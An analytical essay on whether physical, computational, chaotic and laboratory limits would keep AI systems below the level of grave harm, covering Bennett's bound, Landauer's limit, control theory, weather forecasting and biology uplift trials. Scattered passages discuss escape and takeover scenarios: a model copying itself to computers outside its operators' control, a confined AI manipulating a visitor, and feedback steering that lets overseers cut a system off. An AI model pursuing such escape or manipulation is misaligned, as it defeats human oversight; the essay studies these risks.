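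In the earlier paper, *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) also tested the idea on small arithmetic problems. A program was given some of the 16 possible cases of an operation with four bits of input and four of output, and had to work out the rest. With 14 cases to learn from, the weakest policy got every addition right in 68% of trials, compared with 24% for the policy with the shortest description, which is closer to what AIXI would choose. With six cases, the rates were 11% and 10%. For multiplication, they were 46% and 21% with 14 cases, and 5% and 1% with six. These results are encouraging for a method of learning, but the problems were very small.

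The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Suppose the sorting machine later receives a second input, {c}, meaning that the lamp is lit. If a moving arm is correct whenever the lamp is lit, {b} is still a correct policy, and {a, b} is too narrow. But if a moving arm is correct only when there is also a parcel on the belt, {a, b} is correct and {b} is wrong. Nothing in the original task indicates which will be the case.

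Bennett defends the assumption by arguing that any other would mean the environment favors some goals over others. But people, including those who want to misuse an AI system, don't choose tasks at random. Bennett accepts that another way of choosing policies may do better on hand-picked tasks. The bound therefore applies to performance averaged over every conceivable task, and a system can do better than the weakest policy on the few tasks that matter for safety.

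The result also depends on how one counts tasks. In his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) credits the researcher Nora Belrose with finding "a significant error" in the proof, which had miscounted the tasks. Under Bennett's definitions, each policy fits exactly one set of correct outputs for any given set of inputs. A plain count of the larger tasks would therefore give every correct policy the same score, and weaker policies would have no advantage.

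The corrected proof restores the advantage of weak policies by treating tasks with the same correct outputs as one task. In the example, the policy {a, b} allows only two outputs, both already correct, so new inputs can't add any correct outputs, whereas under {b} they can add {b} and {b, c}. Bennett justifies counting this way by saying that two such tasks have the same goal in different circumstances. This choice is defensible, but the theorem depends on it as well as on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely.

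In a 2024 comment on a related paper of Bennett's, Gabriel Simmons asked whether the framework can sort things into several classes. Bennett replies that an extra declarative program can tell the classes apart, a solution Simmons had also pointed out. Neither Simmons's comment nor Belrose's correction concerns safety.

### From the bound to safety

Bennett states the claim about safety in the abstract and again in the closing remarks, where he writes that "physical embodiment severely constrains what is possible". He doesn't name a harm that the bound would prevent or compare the bound with what a system would need to cause that harm. He seems to imply that research on the dangers of AGI assumes a disembodied ideal like AIXI, so if no such thing can exist, the research overstates the danger.

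This doesn't follow, because a system can be dangerous without being ideal. It only has to be better than whoever is defending against it. Chess programs beat every human player, although nobody has shown that they play perfectly.

The bound also concerns how efficiently a system learns, not how much it can do once it has learned. Bennett observes that even a lookup table can make accurate predictions given enough examples, and writes in the thesis that any system that learns can eventually reach any level of skill with enough resources. A model that needed a hundred million examples to learn to break into computer networks would rate as unintelligent on this measure, but it could still break into them.

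Proposition 1 also does not show how far any existing system is from the bound, whether a language model, a robot or a human brain. The brain is a finite physical system, so the same bound applies to people. People have built nuclear weapons within that limit, so the bound cannot by itself rule out grave harm.

Better hardware can also bring a machine closer to the bound. An extra sensor or more memory lets it express more declarative programs, and in his thesis Bennett describes scaling up as, formally, just increasing the size of the vocabulary. In his survey of the field, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) attributes the growth of language models to hardware first developed for video games, which removed a shortage of computing power. He says the present bottlenecks are the amounts of data and energy that models need, and engineers can reduce both.

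The survey also predicts, more boldly, that models such as GPT-4, which rely on approximating patterns in huge amounts of data, will always struggle with novelty. AI systems have since helped to prove long-open mathematical conjectures, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to handle new problems. Bennett could reply that he was criticising only pure approximation. He classes OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a hybrid, because it combines approximation with more structured problem-solving, and he expects AGI to come from such combinations. In that case, the limit applies only to an approach that developers have already moved on from.

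Bennett ends his 2023 paper on computational dualism by advising people who want to build AGI to seek high utility with as small a vocabulary as possible. In his thesis, he argues that living things adapt better than current AI because they leave more of the adapting to their lower levels, such as individual cells. If he is right, engineers could make AI less limited by building machines that do the same. The survey mentions soft robots and self-organising systems of nanoparticles as early attempts to build such machines.

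### What finite vocabularies rule out

The case for the bound is stronger than the closing remarks suggest. Every machine has a finite vocabulary, which Bennett supports in the thesis with the Bekenstein bound, a result from physics that a bounded system can hold only a finite amount of information. Enlarging the vocabulary can also make tasks intractable, meaning that solving them would take an impractical amount of computation.

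The arithmetic supports Bennett's argument. A vocabulary of k facts that can all be true together gives 2^k statements. Three facts give 8 statements, but 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could check them one by one to find the weakest correct policy, and doubling a computer's speed would let it handle only one more fact in the same time.

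So no machine can have every declarative program in its vocabulary. This limit supports the second premise of the argument from physical embedding, that dependence on a physical environment limits what a system can achieve. It doesn't support the third, that the limit lies below the level of grave harm, because a machine can act well without checking every statement. Bennett himself writes in the survey that approximation copes well with problems that have a very large number of possible states. People crossing a busy street face the same huge number of combinations and usually cross safely.

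Bennett's thesis also lists superintelligent code "escaping its box" among the myths that computational dualism has produced. Software is only a state of hardware, he argues, so copying a program creates a new instance that depends on its hardware as much as the first one did. This is true, but if a model copies itself to a computer that its operators don't control, they have still lost control of a working model, whether or not it counts as the same one.

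Bennett also claims to refute the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He argues that a body already implies certain goals, so a designer can't freely combine goals and intelligence. If he is right, the dangerous combinations that worry safety researchers might be rarer than they think. But he also holds that people can build a computer that optimises for any notion of what is correct that they can conceive, and people can conceive of many harmful goals.

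## Limits set by physics

Unlike Bennett's bound, some older results in physics yield figures that can be compared with existing machines. They limit how efficiently and how fast any computer can run, and how well anything can control or predict its surroundings.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Erasing one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, releases heat of at least

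E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, a warm room, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, could therefore erase 350 billion billion bits.

Seth Lloyd of MIT explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* why erasing a bit unavoidably takes energy. Under the laws of physics, two different states of a closed system never become the same state. So when a computer resets a memory cell to 0, the difference between "it was 0" and "it was 1" must be preserved elsewhere. It usually ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

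Current chips use far more energy than this minimum. NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt data centre full of its Vera Rubin chips at 1.4 × 10²¹ four-bit operations per second for training. That is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, about 25 million times Landauer's figure for one bit. But the comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because a single operation erases many bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that even a very efficient chip must switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each four-bit operation. If every switch erases one bit, the data centre uses between 8,000 and 800,000 times the minimum.

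Conventional chips will never close that gap completely. A transistor running at Landauer's minimum would be too unreliable to use, and Ho and colleagues think reliability takes another 10 to 100 times as much energy. Charging the wires between transistors takes still more. Their central estimate for the most efficient possible conventional chip is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the H100, a leading chip of 2023. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. If it is right, the work of the 100-megawatt data centre would need about 300 kilowatts, roughly what a few hundred homes use.

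Engineers who design hardware for robots treat Landauer's limit as remote from practice. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a design for a chip that lets a robot plan its movements, includes a version of the limit but doesn't calculate its value. The design uses the energy needed to switch transistors as a more realistic minimum.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer can avoid it by using steps that erase nothing. Flipping a bit is one such step, because flipping it again restores the original. Charles Bennett (not the Michael Timothy Bennett of the previous section) showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible steps like this. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing as the only way around the limit.

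*Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) points out that a machine could reach Landauer's limit only by staying in equilibrium at every moment, so any erasure that finishes in a finite time uses more energy than the limit. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) warn in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that starting with plenty of blank memory does not avoid the need for energy. A machine can fill that memory with information using almost no energy, but blanking it already took energy.

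Takahashi and Hayashi note that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. Human-level thinking is therefore possible at that power, and 100 megawatts would power five million brains.

### The speed of computation and of light

Energy also limits speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most

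2E/πħ

operations per second. Lloyd applies this to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that puts all its energy to use, including the energy locked up in its mass. By E = mc², that is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Adding processors makes no difference to the total, because each one then has less energy and runs more slowly.

Nobody is going to build this laptop, because its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd also calculates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Even if each of a chip's four-bit operations counts as 3,000 of these simpler ones, the kilogram would be more than 10¹⁵ times as fast as NVIDIA's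 whole data centre.

The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computing system can communicate. A signal takes at least d/c to travel a distance d, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. An H100 completes 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, and Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle. In the 57 milliseconds light needs to get from London to Sydney, the chip completes about 100 million cycles. A system spread across the planet therefore can't work as one fast processor. Its parts have to do most of their work separately and exchange results occasionally.

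This delay does little to protect people. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light, and a signal can travel from London to Sydney and back in less time than that.

### What a controller needs to know

A system that acts on the world also needs information about it. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much a controller can achieve with a given amount of information. They measure disorder by entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify what state something is in. Eight valves, each equally likely to be open or closed, have an entropy of eight bits. Once all eight are certainly closed, the entropy is zero. The theorem is

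ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy a controller can achieve if it takes measurements first, ΔH_open is the most it can achieve without them, and I(X;C) is the information the measurements provide about the system.

Suppose each valve has a button that reverses its position. A controller without sensors can't learn which valves are open by pressing buttons, so ΔH_open is zero. If it has sensors on three valves, it gains three bits and can make sure that those three are closed, but five bits of disorder remain in the other five valves, and no amount of intelligence would help it remove them.

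The result depends on what the buttons do. If each button closed its valve, the controller could close all eight valves blind, and the sensors would add nothing. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a fuller version of the work, specifies that the blind term is the best reduction possible from any starting situation, and concludes that each bit of information allows at most one extra bit of control.

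According to the theorem, a system's power depends on its sensors, so operators can limit its control over something by withholding data about it. The inequality is a fixed limit, but the amount of information a system receives can be increased, and it is usually large already. An ordinary video call carries more than a million bits per second.

The theorem also limits only the creation of order. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to reduce entropy a prerequisite for control. Keeping a chemical plant running safely requires a lot of that ability, but wrecking the plant may not, because somebody who opens every valve at once needs almost no information about where the chemicals will go.

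### Chaos and the weather

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. If an error starts at size ε₀ and doubles every τ days, its size after t days is

ε(t) = ε₀ × 2^(t/τ)

If a forecast's error starts at ε₀ and doubles every τ days, it reaches a size L that makes the forecast useless after τ × log₂(L/ε₀) days. When errors double daily, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). Extending it by another ten days would require measurements a million times more precise than the original ones.

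The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that weather is even harder to predict, because smaller errors grow faster. Suppose the first halving of the error adds a day to the forecast, the next half a day, the next a quarter of a day, and so on. The total gain can then never exceed two days, however good the instruments become. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and meteorologists have long held that it limits detailed forecasts to roughly two weeks.

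Earlier researchers estimated that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. But AI models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many measures, according to Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast air movements, so the models learn the average effect of those movements without the rapid error growth. They ran four versions of one such model, Pangu-Weather. The version with one-day steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps behaved more like the real atmosphere, with errors that grew much faster, and its forecasts were useful for only two days.

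Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They took forecasts for 2020 by GraphCast, another AI weather model, and repeatedly adjusted the starting data until the forecasts matched the observed weather. This cut the error at ten days by 86%, and some skill remained after 30 days. But they needed to know the later weather to find the adjustments, and nobody can yet find them in advance. Part of the gain came from cancelling out GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted data to Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

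So it may be possible to forecast weather further ahead than meteorologists thought. The estimate of 10³⁰ years assumed a particular method of learning from the records, and a better method made it irrelevant. Other calculated limits may also depend on the method they assume.

### Superintelligence without omniscience

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the entire future. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to argue that no real superintelligence could come close to doing this. They assume a system that has as much intelligence and computing power as one likes but is still subject to the laws of physics.

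The argument from chaos is that approximate knowledge of the present doesn't give even approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's distant future. Instruments have limited precision and quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurement, so some uncertainty always remains, and chaos magnifies it. In a pinball example quoted in *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. At that rate, an error the width of an atom grows to the width of the ball after about 12 bounces.

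Heninger and Johnson accept that some things about chaotic systems remain predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but that day will almost certainly be warmer than a day in January. They add that in some systems the averages also shift chaotically, which rules out even this kind of forecast.

AI Impacts is most interested in chaos in the human brain, because single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. If this makes important parts of human behaviour unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the strong claim that people are altogether unpredictable "clearly false", since people can predict some human behaviour long in advance. It treats the weaker claim, that some aspects of behaviour are chaotic, as the interesting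 one.

Even the weaker claim would undermine one kind of story about AI. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a confined AI that makes a remark to a visitor. The remark slightly changes the visitor's tone of voice with the next person they meet, which starts a chain of events that only the AI could foresee. This plan requires predicting a series of people's reactions from a single conversation, and if errors grow at each step, no amount of intelligence can make it reliable.

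### Steering instead of predicting

One objection to the argument from chaos, made in *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, is that the same reasoning applies equally to humans. Humans can't predict their chaotic world well, yet they regularly carry out ambitious plans. A good objection to superintelligence would have to show why chaos should prevent it from doing the same.

People manage partly by correcting their course as they go. A pinball player watches the ball and uses the flippers when it comes near, instead of predicting 12 bounces ahead. Touchette and Lloyd showed that if uncertainty grows by a factor of 2^λ at each step, the controller has to gather at least λ bits per step to keep the system in the desired state. If uncertainty grows fivefold at each bounce, the minimum is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per bounce. To keep the uncertainty within ten centimetres after the next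 bounce, the player needs to know the ball's position to within two centimetres now.

Over 12 bounces this adds up to 28 bits, enough to locate a point along the ball's width to within the width of an atom. The forecaster needs all 28 bits from one impossibly precise measurement at the start, while the player collects them a few at a time by looking. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies the same theory to turbulent flow along a wall, which is chaotic, and reduces drag by using sensors and actuators to counter the turbulence as it develops.

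Steering by feedback works only while the controller keeps watching and acting. A pinball player who walks away from the machine soon loses the ball. A superintelligence that can't cause a catastrophe with one clever remark would need continuing access to information and to some means of acting on it. That gives people more chances to notice what it is doing and cut it off.

An agent can also choose plans that don't depend on long forecasts. A burglar with a copied key, for example, doesn't need to predict the guard's thoughts days ahead. Chaos protects computers especially poorly, because engineers design them to respond the same way every time to the same input. An attacker can often test an intrusion on a copy of the software and expect it to work on the original.

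In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman make a related argument that AI won't take over by out-planning people at "3-dimensional chess", though they acknowledge they haven't proved this mathematically. If they are right, people have less to fear from intricate long-range schemes, but plans like the burglar's would still be a threat.

### Physical ceilings and grave harm

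These results strongly support the second premise, that physical dependence limits what a system can achieve. They give much weaker support to the third, that these limits are low enough to prevent grave harm.

The limits on energy and computing speed are far above what today's machines and the human brain achieve. Like Bennett's bound, they therefore do not rule out an AI doing any of the harm that people have already done.

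The speed of light and chaos already limit what engineers and forecasters can do, but grave harm is still possible within those limits. In the thirteenth century, Mongol armies devastated much of Asia even though their orders travelled no faster than a horse and their commanders couldn't forecast the next month's weather. Chaos rules out some routes to catastrophe, such as a single remark that sets everything in motion, but a system could still cause a catastrophe if it had a route that required only short forecasts and frequent corrections.

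## Limits set by experiments, materials and motor control

AI systems could do plenty of harm within the laws of physics, but most projects in the physical world run into other obstacles first. For example, cells take a night to grow, no supplier stocks the right chemical, or a robot knocks a ball the wrong way. These obstacles limit a system far more tightly than physics does, so they could plausibly keep it below the level of grave harm, as the third premise requires. But scientists and engineers work to remove such obstacles, which makes the fourth premise, that the limits stay in place, harder to defend.

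### Intelligence saturation

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu use the term "intelligence saturation" for a common pattern in which more intelligence helps with a task, but each further addition helps less. Kording gives the example of baseball in *Intelligence saturation*. Predicting where a ball will go takes impressive computation, but a player with an infinitely clever brain would still miss balls that are too far away or too fast for human muscles.

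Kording and Marinescu divide the economy into an intelligence sector, where people can do the work purely by processing information, and a physical sector, where the work needs bodies, machines or presence. AI is quickly making work in the intelligence sector cheaper. Kording estimates that the price of a language model's output halves about every six months, while assembly equipment and operating theatres are not getting cheaper at a similar rate. The two sectors are complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. A better controller helps a car factory, but computation alone cannot produce a car.

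A simple formula of the kind economists use for complements shows how saturation works. Let I be the amount of intelligence, P the physical capacity and Y the output, with

Y = 2IP / (I + P)

If I and P both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Output never reaches 2 unless P grows too.

The result depends heavily on how easily intelligence can substitute for physical capacity. Suppose the formula were Y = ((√I + √P)/2)², which describes inputs that can replace each other fairly well. A hundred times as much intelligence would then raise output about thirtyfold, and output would have no upper limit. Kording says that everything in the model depends on how substitutable the two are, and that nobody is measuring this. He expects the truth to lie between an economic explosion and negligible change.

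Both formulas also hold P fixed while I grows. In a comment on Kording's post, a reader objects that the main thing holding robots back may be a lack of intelligence, not poor hardware. If so, better AI would soon raise P. This is the most serious objection to treating saturation as a lasting limit, and experiments with robots bear on it directly.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, discussed the same pattern in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) under the name "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. He listed several factors that can limit even a very intelligent system: the speed at which cells, animals and machines operate, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human institutions and the laws of physics. Despite these limits, he predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress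 in biology into five to ten, a tenfold speedup, because he thought intelligence would gradually find ways around the other factors, for example by inventing a test in a dish that replaces a slow test in animals.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change than Amodei does, with AI taking decades to transform the economy. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. Technology has made people vastly more powerful over the centuries, while their biology has hardly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a more capable AI system does not automatically become a more powerful one. They and Amodei agree that intelligence needs other inputs, and disagree mostly about how fast those inputs can grow.

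None of this says whether the plateau lies below the level of grave harm.

### A hundred-day project

The same effect appears in the time a project takes. Suppose people spend 70 days of a 100-day research project thinking (reading, planning, analysing results) and 30 days doing laboratory work. An AI system then takes over the thinking.

| Change | Days needed | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 + 30 = 100 | 1 |
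| Thinking 10 times faster | 7 + 30 = 37 | 2.7 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.7 + 30 = 30.7 | 3.3 |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 0.07 + 30 = 30.07 | 3.3 |
| Thinking 100 times faster, laboratory time halved | 0.7 + 15 = 15.7 | 6.4 |

The first tenfold improvement in thinking saves 63 days, the second saves 6.3 days and the third saves about 15 hours. After that, buying a second set of laboratory equipment does far more good than buying a faster model. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors can't speed up the part of a program that has to run in sequence. If thinking takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the gain is

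1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the gain stays below 1/(1 − p), which is 3.33 for this project.

The formula treats the 30 days of laboratory work as fixed, but the amount of work depends on how well the AI system plans it. Once thinking is fast, its quality matters much more than its speed. If the system chooses its experiments well enough to need only a third of them, the project takes 10.7 days and the gain is 9.3. If it plans carelessly and the laboratory has to do everything twice, the project takes 60.7 days and the gain falls to 1.6, even though the thinking is still 100 times faster.

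The example also concerns only one project. A system with access to more laboratories can work on other projects while it waits for results. Each project still takes at least 30 days, but a hundred of them can finish on the same day. Spending money on more laboratories can therefore increase how much gets done in total, but money often can't shorten the waiting time in each experiment, which limits how soon any one result arrives.

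### More ideas than experiments

In mathematics, p is close to 1. In 2026 Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and neither required any experiments. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) attributes some of AI's success in mathematics to how easily results can be checked. A program can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions and test each one with very little effort. In biomedicine every test is slow and expensive, and it often answers only part of the question.

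Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as running experiments and collecting data, and 41% had a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses than before. The researchers recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI, so the true shares could be lower. Still, a growing backlog is what one would expect if thinking had sped up but lab work had not.

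Of the scientists who save time by using AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories, told Hall that automation still covers a fairly narrow range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Experiments with animals are much harder to automate, and automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

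AI agents are limited by their choice of experiments as well as by the laboratory. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested whether agents can decide which experiment to do next. They took 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave each agent only the evidence available at the time, and compared its choice with the laboratory's. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Speed was not the problem, since Astra needed about five minutes per decision and Opus about 35.

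This test penalises an agent for choosing a good experiment that the laboratory did not choose, and it covers only 20 decisions. Still, if agents often pick the wrong experiment, some of the delay that looks physical comes from poor planning. Reilly and colleagues also found that a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. Problems of that kind have tended to shrink as models improve.

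### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Researchers in biology have compared knowing and doing more directly, by measuring how much AI helps beginners with each. Two papers from 2026 report such trials, and participants in both used models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of difficult computer-based questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several AI models, while others had only the internet. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, those with AI scored 28% on average and those without it scored 5%. Experts who used the internet but no AI scored 22%.

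Across all the tasks, novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of a right answer compared with those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, accuracy was just over 17% with AI and about 5% without. That is roughly three and a half times as high, which is still a large gain.

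The models often did even better when Zhang and colleagues tested them without the novices. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI help scored 25%, so the person asking the questions had become the limiting factor for this kind of task.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied laboratory work done by hand. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, without an instructor, to complete tasks that together model the making of a virus. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily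 be due to chance (P = 0.759).

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62 times, includes values below 1, which would mean that AI reduces the chance of success.

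So few people finished that the trial was too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their result is therefore evidence against a very large effect but quite compatible with a moderate one. It still surprised people who know the subject. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. Hong and colleagues quote forecasts of 27% with AI and 12% without.

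The two trials differ in more than manual work, so they do not establish that AI supplies the knowledge and manual work is the main barrier. The comparison is fairly good in that the models were similar, and those in the laboratory trial had their safety filters switched off, so refusals do not explain the difference in results. But Zhang and colleagues scored answers to separate questions, whereas Hong and colleagues required a sequence of successes, in which one failure ruins the result. The laboratory tasks also took weeks, and 40% of the AI group in the laboratory never showed a model a picture of their work, so they got less help than was available.

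Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the conversations and notebooks from the laboratory trial. They looked at one task that begins with a choice of materials and method, which a person can work out entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them (about 21%) completed the task, which suggested that poor manual skill was the main problem. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials, and then used those. They found that only 29 people had started their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, which raises the completion rate to 41%.

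The models had often given these people bad advice, so much of what looked like a physical barrier was a lack of intelligence in the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. But part of the barrier was physical, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Those 29 may also have been more careful than the rest, in which case better advice would help the others less than their 41% success rate suggests.

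Other evidence points to larger gains. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for one demanding virology task as those using only the internet. The institute checked feasibility in a laboratory. It also reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at difficult laboratory work with AI. The trial by Hong and colleagues used different tasks and measures, so these findings don't contradict it, but they make it risky to treat 5.2% as a general estimate of what a beginner with AI can do.

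The 5.2% result is also becoming outdated. In an article for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the trial notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial, which cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. Careful trials of physical skill are slow, so by the time their results appear, the leading companies have replaced the models tested. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year to keep up.

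### Six months in an automated laboratory

How well beginners carry out a model's instructions by hand may not be the best guide to what AI can do in a laboratory, because a model can also send instructions to machines. Robots did most of the handling in the protein experiment that OpenAI ran with Ginkgo Bioworks, and the elapsed time shows where delays remained.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that the best of more than 36,000 mixtures (29,527 by another count in the paper) made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best earlier method. The mixture also yielded 27% more protein. The work took six months.

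Very little of the six months was unavoidable waiting for chemical reactions. Each batch of mixtures usually needed about 20 hours to react, so six rounds in sequence would take at least 120 hours, or five days. The laboratory could not have finished that quickly with its equipment, because it could not run all the mixtures of a round at once and also needed time to measure them. But most of the remaining time went to things that more machines, better software and better organisation could shorten. The project did speed up. The last three rounds took two months, although they involved almost exactly as many plates of mixtures as the first three.

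People still prepared the chemicals and loaded and unloaded the machines in the "autonomous lab". Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols the robots followed, while GPT-5 chose only what went into each mixture. When early results varied too much between identical mixtures, people tested the chemicals by hand and changed several of them. They also improved two of the main ingredients before the fourth round. In that round, GPT-5 got internet access, data analysis tools and a paper describing the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but it is impossible to say how much of the improvement was due to the model.

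Materials also limited the experiments. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additional ingredients, and people bought those they could find. Most of the enzymes it proposed were not for sale, so they could not be used. Smith and colleagues also observe that materials, not wages, make up most of the cost of experiments in an automated laboratory. Automating the manual work therefore exposed materials as another bottleneck, and Chollet thought progress usually happens this way.

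The experiment had no comparison group, such as human scientists or ordinary optimisation software with the same robots and budget. It shows that a model can direct a large series of experiments to a useful result, but not that it does so better than the alternatives. The task also suited robots unusually well, because every experiment used a tiny quantity of liquid in a standard plate and a machine could read the result from how brightly the protein glowed. OpenAI acknowledges that the results cover only one protein and one production system.

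Some kinds of research involve much longer waits, such as Kording's example of testing new treatments on people. If doctors want to know whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years, they have to wait five years, no matter how clever the person or machine that designed the drug. Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by finding an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts the later outcome. But they need long studies to find out whether the sign is reliable.

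### Fetching a beach ball

Robots provide the clearest test of whether the physical sector is short of hardware or of intelligence. Anthropic's two Project Fetch experiments used an off-the-shelf robot dog, so the hardware stayed much the same while the AI improved.

In the first phase, in August 2025, the team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks in a day and the team without it finished six. Ilie and colleagues found that Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. This was difficult because there were several ways to connect and much of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed some of the wrong advice, gave up on the easiest method and made no progress until the organisers gave it a hint.

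The team using Claude still misjudged a distance. The team members told their robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off before it hit anything.

The first phase also included a check of whether the model of the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the tasks alone. It couldn't, and like the team without AI, it got stuck on connecting to the robot. Ilie and colleagues tried again in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the times were:

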